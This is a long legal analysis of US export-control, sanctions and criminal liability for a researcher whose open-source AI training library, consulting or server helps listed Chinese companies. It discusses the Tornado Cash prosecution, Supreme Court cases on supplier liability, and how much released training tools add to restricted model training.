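Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned cloud companies about abetting violations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) said these companies were expected to ask whether a customer meant to export the trained model, and to apply for a licence if necessary. A researcher whose code had only been downloaded would have had no customer to ask.

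Under section 744.6, BIS can also notify a specific US person that she needs a licence because her activity "could involve" support for one of the listed uses or users. It may do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The notice could reach the researcher halfway through her contract and settle any doubt about whether she needed a licence. Not receiving one does not protect her if she already knew enough to need a licence.

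The BIS and OFAC rules on help are designed not to overlap. Section 744.6 applies only to activity that no other federal agency already regulates, so if OFAC listed the company, OFAC rather than BIS would regulate any help that OFAC prohibited. A BIS licence would not excuse a breach of sanctions.

### Does publishing to everyone count as support?

Section 744.6 does not make clear whether a researcher needs a licence to publish a training library if she knows that a Chinese military-intelligence agency will use it. Paragraph (b) contains general prohibitions, including the ban on helping military intelligence. Paragraph (c)(2) covers help with making advanced chips in China and other D:5 countries. Paragraph (d)(1)(ii) excludes published software and the results of fundamental research from (c)(2), but no similar exclusion applies to (b).

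An American in Berlin who sends a copy of a public library to the agency in China is arguably helping a restricted party, because BIS attached its exclusion for published software to only one paragraph. The general exclusion in § 734.7 does not obviously fill the gap. It determines whether software is subject to the EAR, and BIS revised § 744.6 in 2021 to make clear that the section applies even when the items are not. On a literal reading, published software is an "item not subject to the EAR", so she would be shipping such an item between foreign countries for a forbidden user.

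The stronger argument is that posting code publicly is not a service to the restricted parties who use it. People normally perform a service for someone in particular, and the author has taken on no task for any of the code's users. Most of the definition's examples, such as buying, storing, servicing, financing and transporting, are dealings in a particular transaction. BIS said it made the 2021 change to cover foreign-origin items, which is a reason to catch an American who brokers a sale of German machinery to a Chinese weapons plant, but not a reason to catch someone who posts code online. If publishing were a service to every reader, an American who wrote a textbook on signal processing might need a licence once she learned that military-intelligence officers were studying it. A court would probably avoid that reading because it would raise the same free-speech objections as the encryption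 rules did.

In a proposed rule of July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) said it was "longstanding policy" that the restrictions on US persons do not apply to activities relating to items that § 734.3(b) places outside the EAR, such as published material and fundamental research. It proposed adding this exclusion to the definition of support. As of August 2026, BIS had not amended § 744.6 to make that change.

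A policy statement in a proposed rule protects researchers less than a regulation would, since BIS could change its mind. But the agency would struggle to penalise an author for publishing code after telling the public that its rules did not cover it. This nearly settles the question of liability for the researcher's first act, publishing the code.

The same statement is harder to apply to her other acts, because BIS referred to activities "relating to" items outside the EAR. Answering an engineer's questions about a published library relates to published software, and so does tuning the library under contract. If the policy covers both, an American could work full-time for a Chinese military-intelligence agency without a licence as long as the software was open source.

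BIS almost certainly did not mean that. Earlier in the same document, it described § 744.6 as covering assistance that involves no items subject to the EAR, and help with software that anyone can download is an obvious example. A more sensible reading is that the policy protects the release of the code and anything else the author publishes, but not private work she does for one recipient. However, BIS's wording is broader than that, and a defendant could quote it.

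The November 2026 rule on remote access does not seem to resolve any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes no change to § 744.6, and Morrison Foerster lists none among the main changes.

### The proposal to widen support

The July 2024 proposal would also have greatly broadened the restrictions on help. In December 2022 Congress had authorised controls on Americans' activities connected with foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS proposed using this power to require a licence for supporting foreign military users, certain military production, and intelligence services in general, not only military intelligence. It also proposed extending its separate rule on exports to military users from six countries to all D:5 countries and Macau, and applying it to all items subject to the EAR.

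Suppose the Chinese company is training a model to plan supply routes for the army. This is military work but not obviously military intelligence, so a US person may currently be able to help without a licence under § 744.6, though other rules restrict what she may send to the company. Under the proposal, she would probably need a licence.

The proposal's exclusion for published items would therefore have removed the doubt about releasing the researcher's library, but the proposal would also have barred her from assisting more of the company's possible customers.

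BIS also proposed to exempt shipping lines and airlines that routinely carry goods, because they are generally not involved in arranging the sale. The exemption was for carriers, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to a website that hosts millions of code repositories, since it does not choose what its users download. The reasoning would not help a maintainer who spends an afternoon on one user's bug.

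The comment period closed in September 2024, and by August 2026 BIS had not made the proposed changes to § 744.6. It has since used § 744.24, the number the proposal had reserved for its rule on intelligence services, for the new controls on data centres. BIS could still return to the idea under another number, and the authority Congress gave it in 2022 does not depend on this proposal.

### Comparing the five acts

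The researcher's legal position depends on the company's status and, under the export rules, on what she knows about the model's purpose. The table compares three versions of the hypothetical. In the third, the company is on the Entity List only, and she knows that a Chinese military-intelligence agency will use the model.

| What she does | OFAC has also listed the company | Entity List only, no known intelligence use | Known military-intelligence use |
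|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the library | Probably exempt as informational material | No licence needed | No licence needed under BIS's stated policy |
| Merges the engineer's patch | Risky, because it serves the company's chips | No licence needed | Unclear |
| Helps the engineer | Probably a prohibited service | Depends on whether her answers are public | Probably needs a licence |
| Tunes the library under contract | Prohibited service | Needs a licence to send the custom code | Needs a licence |
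| Runs the server | Prohibited service | Unclear | Needs a licence |

The patch is the hardest case under the export rules. The researcher receives code, checks it and publishes the result, so the company gets nothing that the rest of the world does not. But the patch saves the company work with every later release, and if she knows about the intelligence use, this is a benefit in the ordinary sense. Her best defence is that all of her work went into a public release, which BIS's policy seems meant to protect.

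If she emails the engineer an explanation of how to keep his training run from stalling, she may need a licence, because the Entity List restrictions cover unpublished technical information as well as software. If she posts the same explanation on the project's public bug tracker, it is probably published under § 734.7. Posting it publicly would protect her much less under sanctions, because she would still be writing new material in answer to a sanctioned company's employee, the two-way exchange that the Linux Foundation warns against.

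Private help of this kind is common in the industry, and not only from open-source authors. An engineer at an American chip company might show a Chinese customer how to get more out of chips that the customer bought legally. Working for an American employer does not exempt the engineer from all of Section 744.6. BIS exempts such employees from the restrictions on help with advanced chip-making, but not from the general prohibitions on support for weapons and military intelligence.

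The contract is a clearer case of help than the bug reports because nothing about it is public. The researcher agrees to do a particular job, the company directs the work, and the settings are bespoke in the Third Circuit's sense. Payment makes these facts easier to prove, but her position would be much the same if she worked for free.

Running the server involves her most deeply in the training run, but the law is uncertain when the company is on the Entity List and there is no known intelligence use. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing would favour her. The November 2026 rule narrowed those opinions for advanced chips but did not address a modest machine that merges other people's results.

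But her server also sends an updated copy of the model to the company's sites after every exchange. BIS might regard the updated weights as unpublished technology that she is exporting to a listed party. It classified the weights of some models as technology in a category it has since withdrawn. She would reply that the company is only getting back the results of a calculation on its own model, as any cloud customer does. She could avoid the question by publishing the server software and letting the company run it.

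## What the developer must know or intend

US law uses several standards for what a developer must know or intend, and a developer can meet one without meeting the next. An American who answers a restricted party's question about her software can owe a civil penalty even if she didn't know who was asking. To imprison her for the same answer, prosecutors would have to prove that she knew she was breaking the law.

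### From strict liability to purpose

OFAC can impose a civil penalty for a sanctions violation without proving that the person knew anything about the recipient or the rules. The maximum set in January 2025 is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Since April 2024 the government has had ten years to bring such a case under IEEPA, up from five.

Knowledge still affects the size of the penalty, because OFAC's enforcement guidelines list recklessness and awareness as reasons to raise it. For an ordinary transaction worth less than $1,000, the calculation usually starts at $1,000. The volunteer in Ohio who unknowingly helped a firm owned by a listed person would probably get a warning letter at worst.

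Ordinary export violations are similar. If the researcher emails unpublished code to the listed company without a licence, BIS does not have to show that she had ever looked at the Entity List. The maximum civil penalty under the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, as set in January 2025. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting.

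Other rules, including the restrictions on help in § 744.6, apply only to people with knowledge. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes an "awareness of a high probability" that something is so, and BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. BIS's guidance tells exporters that they need not investigate a customer if there are no red flags. If there are, they must ask about them and may not "self-blind" by discouraging the customer from sharing information. For example, if an engineer starts writing from a private address the week after BIS lists his employer, a maintainer who asks him not to mention his job makes her legal position worse.

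Crimes under both statutes require wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about a man who sold pistols without a federal licence, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. Courts have generally applied the same standard to export and sanctions cases, so if a developer hides a client behind a code name, that may be evidence that she knew her conduct was unlawful, even if she has never read the EAR.

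Purpose is the most demanding standard, and it applies when a developer is accused of helping someone else commit a crime. An accomplice must want the crime to succeed, although the Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that active participation with full knowledge can be enough to show this. An accomplice faces the same maximum sentence as the person she helped.

| What the government must prove | Example | Maximum penalty |
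|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her state of mind | She helps an employee of an SDN-listed firm, unaware that OFAC has listed it | $377,700 or twice the transaction's value |
| Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability | She tunes software for a Chinese military-intelligence agency | $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, and a ban on exporting |
| Wilfulness | She does the same work after her lawyer tells her that she needs a licence | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
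| Purpose | She helps a smuggler get restricted chips to the company | The same as for the smuggler |

### Some user or this user

Anyone who publishes a popular tool knows, in a sense, that restricted parties will use it. Suppose 20,000 people download the researcher's library and, on average, one download in 2,000 comes from a listed company. If the downloads are independent, the probability that at least one listed company has the library is

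$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{20000}\approx 0.99995.$$

The developer can be almost certain that some downloader works for a listed company, but the probability that any particular one does is only one in 2,000. It therefore matters a great deal whether liability requires her to know that some user is restricted or that a specific user is.

Licence requirements usually concern a particular recipient, which favours the narrower reading. Section 744.6 makes this less certain, because it covers a service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" a forbidden user, and the developer of any widely used tool knows that it may do so. If that were enough, the knowledge requirement would protect almost nobody who publishes useful software. BIS's old encryption rule rejected a similar inference, that posting software establishes knowledge, and under its stated policy on published items BIS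 need not decide the point for training libraries.

The researcher's knowledge becomes more specific as she deals with the company. When she publishes the code, she has only general knowledge that somebody on a list will probably download it. When she merges the patch, she knows one user by name and knows that the company he works for wants to run the library on its own chips, but she doesn't know what the company will train or when.

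The bug reports reveal much more. A log from a stalled run may show how many chips the company is using, how large the model is and what the data folders are called. If a folder name refers to intercepted communications, she has a red flag. Many projects ask every user to remove private details before posting a log, and she could too. If she asked only this engineer, and only after noticing the folder, it would look like self-blinding.

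Under the contract she can ask what the model is for, and a careful consultant would get the answer in writing. She may generally rely on that answer if nothing suggests it is false. But BIS's guidance lists a customer's reluctance to discuss the end use as a red flag, so she could not treat a refusal to answer as permission to continue.

When she runs the server, she has a copy of the model and could load it and ask it questions. No rule requires an operator to do this without a reason. But if there were already signs of an intelligence use, BIS could point out that she could easily have checked.

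### A thank-you email

Suppose instead that the researcher has only published the library, and an engineer at the listed company later emails her to say that his team has used it to train a large model across three sites. She now knows who used the library and for which training run.

The email does not make her earlier release unlawful, because liability depends on what she knew when she acted, and published software is outside the EAR anyway. She can leave the library up and publish the next version, even though she now knows the name of one person who will download it.

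A polite private reply to the engineer contains nothing that BIS controls. But if she adds a page of unpublished advice about his graph, she is sending technology to a listed party, and she can't claim that she didn't know who he was.

Whether she may help also depends on what the email says. If he says the model is a shopping assistant, § 744.6 does not prevent her from helping, though the Entity List still limits what she may send. If he says it will sort intercepted messages for the army's intelligence branch, she needs a licence for any further help. If he mentions that a dealer abroad "took care of the paperwork" for his American chips, she has reason to suspect smuggling and should not help keep those chips running.

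Deleting the email and blocking the address would protect her poorly, since BIS can treat deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge and the engineer still has his copy. She would do better to keep the email, give him no private help, and continue fixing bugs that any user might encounter.

The remaining case is a bug she learns about only because he wrote to her. If she fixes it in the next public release, the company benefits from having contacted her, but she has given it nothing she has not given everyone else. This is probably safe under the export rules if she knows of no intelligence use. It would be riskier if OFAC had listed the company, because she would have done new work in response to a sanctioned user's report.

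### Suppliers in the Supreme Court

Since 2023 the Supreme Court has decided four cases in which plaintiffs sued a supplier over what its customers or other users did. The suppliers won all four, but only three of the decisions concerned the supplier's state of mind.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack on an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017, in which a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that allows claims against anyone who aids and abets certain acts of terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State recruited and raised money on their platforms, had removed too little of its material, and had recommended that material to sympathetic users.

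The justices unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, their recommendation systems treated its posts like any others, and they had no close connection to the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court's concern that ordinary merchants could otherwise be liable for any misuse of their goods. The Court said that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing.

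The Court left room for a claim against an arm's-length supplier who provides routine services in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that the sale itself is culpable. Its example was *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company mailed a country doctor far more morphine than his practice could need. A training library offered to everyone looks like the platforms in *Taamneh*. Making custom settings for one customer comes closer to providing a service in an unusual way, though the customer would still have to be doing something wrong.

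In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gunmakers over weapons that traffickers carried to drug cartels. A federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to show that the gunmakers had themselves broken the law, in this case by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales. Mexico alleged that the gunmakers knew some dealers sold to traffickers, kept supplying those dealers through distributors, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members.

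The Court again ruled unanimously for the suppliers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and the manufacturers treated the suspect dealers no better than the rest. Their failure to police the distribution chain was at most indifference. A researcher who knows that some of her users are on a restricted-party list, and does nothing to find out which, is in a similar position.

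In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), music companies had repeatedly notified Cox, an internet provider, that particular subscribers were downloading songs illegally, and Cox had kept many of them connected. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court overturned the verdict because contributory copyright infringement requires intent. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. The justices rejected an appeals court's view that it was enough to keep supplying someone the provider knew would infringe.

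The decision built on two earlier ones. In 1984 the Court had protected the sale of video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it had ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, because it had actively encouraged piracy, for example by marketing the software to users of Napster, a similar service. Similarly, a researcher who introduces her repository as a way to get around chip controls gives prosecutors evidence of her purpose, whereas describing the same code as a way to train across small sites explains what it does.

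Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule because they thought it left providers with little reason to act on infringement notices, as Congress had tried to encourage them to do. A similar objection applies to tools. If specific knowledge never mattered, a maintainer who received the engineer's email could give him more and more help and still call herself neutral.

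The fourth case, *Cisco v. Doe*, decided the least about knowledge, though its allegations were the most troubling. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government has suppressed, alleged that Cisco developed surveillance technology that let the authorities identify and detain them. They sued for aiding and abetting torture and other abuses under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed and held that knowing assistance was enough for liability.

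The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. The majority held that courts may not create new claims under the 1789 statute, because that power belongs to Congress. It also held that a separate law, which allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture, does not extend to those who help the torturer. Three justices dissented at least in part. The Court did not decide whether Cisco knew what its technology was for or whether building it was wrongful. If a researcher tuned her library for a surveillance agency, the agency's victims could no longer use these two laws against her, but the ruling would not affect BIS's power to penalise her.

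None of the four rulings binds BIS or OFAC when they enforce their own rules. The rulings came from civil suits that sought to hold a supplier liable for someone else's wrong. An American who provides a prohibited service to a sanctioned company breaks the rule herself, and that rule determines what she must know. *Cox* also rested partly on the idea that Congress usually creates secondary liability expressly, as it did in the sanctions and export statutes.

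*Smith & Wesson* would matter most if prosecutors charged the researcher as an accomplice, because the Court was interpreting federal criminal law on aiding and abetting. The other cases could help her less directly. A judge deciding whether publishing a library was a "service" to a military-intelligence agency would know that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to treat offering a tool to everyone as participation in what some users do with it.

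### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The Tornado Cash case tested these ideas directly on open-source developers. Cryptocurrency transactions on Ethereum are public, so anyone who links a person to an account can trace that person's transactions. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a program that makes them harder to trace. Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool and receive a secret password that lets them later withdraw the same amount to a different account. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

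Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov were among the developers who released Tornado Cash in 2019. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that act automatically when someone uses them. According to the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter the pools or shut them down.

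Donors to Ukraine, people worried about theft, and North Korean hackers all used the mixer Tornado Cash. In August 2022 OFAC put it on the SDN List, alleging that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The listing included the website and 37 smart contracts. OFAC said people could still interact with the open-source code, but not use it to make transactions.

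Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for them. IEEPA lets the President block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them. Levin, McDonald and colleagues note in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the ruling did not clearly protect contracts that somebody can still change, and that it left open whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could list.

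The property argument would not help the researcher much, because she owns the copyright in her library and the court treated copyrights as a clear example of something a person can own. The court's reasoning on services would help her more. It also held that the contracts were not services, because a service requires human effort and the contracts were only tools for performing one. Judge Castel had likewise linked services to human effort in Griffith's case. On that view, the researcher provides a service if she spends an afternoon on a user's bug report, but not if he simply runs her library on his own machines.

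On 21 March 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2025) took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list and told the trial court that the lawsuit was moot. WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025) reports that the department attributed the decision to the "novel legal and policy issues" of sanctioning activity in a changing technology. The trial judge disagreed that the case was moot and in April barred OFAC from enforcing the listing.

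### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The delisting did not end the criminal cases against the developers. A Dutch court had already convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. US prosecutors had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 with conspiring to launder money, run an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate sanctions. The sanctions charge concerned the Lazarus Group, which OFAC had listed separately, so it did not depend on whether OFAC could list the mixer.

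Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that neither side at Storm's four-week trial in New York in 2025 disputed that he had laundered nothing himself, that he learned criminals were using the mixer, and that some people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes. Prosecutors argued that he kept running and promoting the mixer, knew what it was doing and chose not to add strong safeguards. His lawyers compared the mixer to a hammer or an encrypted messaging app and pointed to the developers' attempts to block some users.

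On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges, so he was neither convicted nor acquitted of those. Juries do not give reasons, so Mayer Brown's suggestion that the jurors were unpersuaded by his claim that he lacked control is only an inference.

Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to set the conviction aside and acquit him on all counts, and she heard his motion in April 2026. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reported in late August that she had not yet ruled. She had set the retrial on the two unresolved charges, which together carry up to 40 years, for 26 April 2027. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, notes that he must still be sentenced on the first conviction whatever happens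 to the other charges. His lawyers have pointed the judge to *Cox*, which fits their argument about a neutral tool, but Congress set a separate knowledge requirement for the charge on which the jury convicted him.

### Promises to developers

While New York prosecutors pursued Storm, Justice Department leaders in Washington were reassuring other developers. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing cryptocurrency mixers for what their users did or for unwitting breaches of regulations. Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". According to WilmerHale's *DOJ Signals Approach to Digital Assets* (2025), he also believes that contributing code to an open-source project does not make someone an accomplice without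 a specific intent to help the crime.

For certain licensing offences involving digital assets, Galeotti said prosecutors would need evidence that the defendant knew the specific legal requirement, which is more than *Bryan* requires. He also promised no new charges of transmitting criminal proceeds against developers whose software is truly decentralised, only automates transfers between users, and gives no third party control of their money. Blanche, by then acting attorney general, repeated the general message in April 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2026).

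Developers cannot rely on these statements in court. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, objected in The Rage that the department had only described how it would use its discretion, leaving prosecutors room to find other charges. Galeotti said prosecutors would consider all of a person's conduct and the services they provide "end-to-end". The promises on licensing and money transmission concern digital assets, not exports, so a training library's author could cite only the general remarks about code and intent.

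Legislation would be more secure. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*, the House passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital-asset markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. In February 2026 members of both parties introduced another bill to protect developers from criminal prosecution. Both bills came out of the dispute over cryptocurrency and were not written with export controls in mind.

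### Writing code and running a service

Storm's supporters say he was prosecuted for writing software, while prosecutors described him as running a business. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, said in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm and his partners paid for critical infrastructure, advertised the service and took more than $12 million in profits. It also stressed that he kept running the service after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for one of the largest thefts.

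That last point is why knowledge counts more heavily against an operator than against someone who only publishes a program. A publisher acts once, with whatever she knows that day. An operator who learns of misuse and keeps running the service can no longer say that she found out too late. Storm's case is difficult because he was in both positions. Nobody could stop the pools after 2020, but he and his partners still supported the website and other features that made the pools easier to use.

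Operating part of the system did not always lead to charges either. Users could pay relayers, third parties who covered the network fee on a withdrawal so that the withdrawal would not reveal who had made the deposit. The Block reports that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government build its case, earned fees as a relayer in 2022. Storm cites this as a double standard. The fees do not show what Chainalysis knew about the transactions it handled, but they suggest that prosecutors' choices depend on more than whether someone wrote code or ran a service.

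The researcher's server is the closest equivalent to what prosecutors accused Storm of running. If she learns during the run that the model is for military intelligence, she can shut the server down that day, and every exchange she processes after learning this is a new act done with knowledge. The library in her public repository is more like the pools, because the company's copy will keep working even if she stops maintaining the library or deletes it.

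Updates fall somewhere between the two. Each release is a new act, and by the tenth she may know a good deal about who plans to use it. The EAR's exclusion for published software still protects her, since it does not depend on what she knows. But in a criminal case, prosecutors could use a series of releases timed to suit one company's training run, along with her emails to its engineer, as evidence that she meant to help that company in particular.

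## How much released tools add to restricted training

If a listed company's engineer thanks the researcher for her library, she learns that his team used it, but not whether they needed it. BIS's rules on help mostly don't depend on whether a tool was needed, since a service that "may assist or benefit" a forbidden user can count as help no matter how little it achieves. But need matters for judging whether withholding tools would slow restricted training, and how much blame a publisher could deserve.

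A released tool contributes the difference between what the restricted party could train with it and what the party could have trained with the next best alternative, such as an older version, a competitor's tool or its own code. The difference can be in capability (a model the party could not otherwise have trained), resources (the same model for less chip time, money or staff) or time (the same model sooner). The party can convert one of these gains into another, so adding them together would count the same gain twice. If a technique frees a month of chip time, the party can finish early or spend the month on a larger model, but not both.

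An excellent tool can therefore add almost nothing. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall 2026) described an openly developed recipe for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model had 129 billion parameters and used 16 billion for each token. The recipe was 6.7 times as fast as the project's earlier one in theory and 3.6 times as fast on the Google chips the project used. A university laboratory that had trained only ordinary models could gain a great deal from the recipe. Zhipu, the listed Chinese developer, would probably gain little because it already had large mixture-of-experts models.

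### Evidence of use

Chinese developers openly build on Western tools. Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, trained a model of 135 billion parameters on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. A footnote in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) lists the training software as MindSpeed and Megatron. Megatron is Nvidia's framework, and MindSpeed is Huawei's library for large training jobs on Ascend. The *MindSpeed* project page cites Megatron and DeepSpeed as examples of existing libraries for splitting models across chips, and presents MindSpeed as a quick way for customers to move to Ascend.

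MindSpeed works with Nvidia's code rather than replacing it. Twinkle's *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide*, written for users of another training library, has them download Megatron-LM version 0.15.3 from Nvidia's public repository and then install the MindSpeed release with the same number. An earlier MindSpeed release was numbered 0.6.0, so Huawei has apparently been following Nvidia's releases for some time.

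Moore Threads, a Chinese chipmaker that BIS listed in 2023, has done much the same. Its *MT-MegatronLM* is a patch that replaces calls to Nvidia's chips with identical calls to Moore Threads' chips. The company reports extensive tests on clusters of thousands of chips.

This kind of adaptation takes continuing work. Huawei's extension for PyTorch translates PyTorch operations into ones that Huawei's Ascend chips can run. According to Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0*, a technical committee oversees the extension, with separate groups for core adaptation and parallel training. For vLLM, a popular library for running finished models, Huawei's chips depend on a separate plugin that rewrites or overrides large parts of vLLM. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) found that the plugin supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that support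 varies by version. A maintainer who merges a patch for Chinese chips takes over a little of this work.

Zhipu released GLM-5 thirteen months after BIS listed the company. Its report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a model of 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, that Zhipu trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Zhipu found it comparable, on average over eight benchmarks, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, leading American models at the time. Zhipu saved memory by dividing the gradients among its chips in a way inspired by ZeRO, the method behind Microsoft's DeepSpeed. It also used Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, to turn gradients into parameter changes.

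Zhipu also relied on PyTorch for one small but important step. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, GLM-5 picks out the most relevant earlier tokens. Some fast versions of this operation sometimes gave different results for the same input, and they badly damaged the model after only a few training steps. Zhipu instead used PyTorch's plain version, which was slightly slower but consistent. It is hard to say what PyTorch contributed here, since Zhipu's engineers could surely have written a consistent version themselves.

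Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. The report describes this work as ranging from low-level code to inference frameworks, which run finished models, so it does not establish that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Chinese chips.

Other groups also train on Ascend chips. *MindVL* (2025) describes a model for text and images trained on them, and cites several MindSpeed libraries and Alibaba's patch for Megatron. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system and also cites MindSpeed. A citation is weaker evidence of use than Huawei's footnote, but both papers fit the same pattern.

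All of this evidence comes from developers who publish. A military institute that downloaded Megatron would have no reason to announce it, and a company selling home-grown chips has some reason to play down its use of foreign code. The reports probably understate how widely restricted parties use these tools, and they contain almost no information about the users BIS worries about most.

### What the techniques save

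Huawei's report gives enough detail to work out what one published technique was worth. To train Pangu Ultra, Huawei divided the model into eight consecutive stages on different groups of chips, like a production line. The later stages have nothing to do while the first pieces of a batch of text make their way down the line, and the early ones wait at the end. With $p$ stages and $n$ pieces, the idle share of the time is

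$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+n}.$$

Huawei began with an idle share of 30.45 per cent, which fits eight stages and 16 pieces, since $7/23\approx0.304$. It then adopted a schedule that Nvidia's Megatron team had published in 2021. Each group of chips handles several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one, so work reaches every group sooner. With six slices per group, the idle share falls to

$$\frac{7}{7+6\times16}\approx0.068,$$

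which matches the 6.8 per cent that Huawei reports. The working share of the time rose from about 70 to 93 per cent, so on this measure alone the same chips did about a third more training.

After this change and careful balancing, the chips ran at about 43 per cent of their theoretical peak speed. Further improvements by Huawei raised this to 52 per cent, enough for about a fifth more training in the same time. One was an attention routine for Ascend that does the job FlashAttention does on Nvidia chips.

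Neither gain is a contribution as defined above. Huawei's engineers might have thought of the thinner slices themselves, and their 43 per cent starting point already included Megatron and ZeRO. To measure what the foreign tools added, Huawei would have had to train the same model without them, and no company has a reason to use thousands of chips for that experiment.

Headline figures can also exaggerate a saving because they often cover only part of the work. FlashAttention's two- to threefold speed-up, for example, applies only to attention. If attention takes 40 per cent of the training time and a new version is 2.5 times as fast, the whole run takes $0.6+0.4/2.5=0.76$ of its former time. A 24 per cent saving is still large for a free tool, but the company gains it only if its current attention code is slow.

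### Training across distant sites

Low-communication training could add capability as well as cut costs, because a company might use it to train a model too large for any one of its sites. Several groups have publicly tested it at increasing scale.

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. Its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 8.3 minutes combining their results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model seven times as large. Participants trained alone for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an automatic scoring system rejected poor contributions.

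Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics cards connected over the internet. No participant held the whole model.

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 112 H100 chips in all | Chips computing 82.1% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
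| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 over 40 days | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a central H100 cluster |

These runs used modest amounts of computing. By Pluralis's figures, the pooled machines had a nominal speed of about 40,000 trillion operations a second, roughly that of 41 H100s. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s, far fewer than the 760 or so needed to reach the data-centre threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Covenant-72B, the largest of these public runs, took about $5\times10^{23}$ operations for its 1.1 trillion tokens. A listed company had already used about fourteen times as many to train GLM-5.

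Efficiency depends on more than the time chips spend computing, because the separate copies of the model drift apart and learn a little less from the same work. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.5 for K2, a model of similar size trained on a central cluster, but did slightly worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training at a distance.

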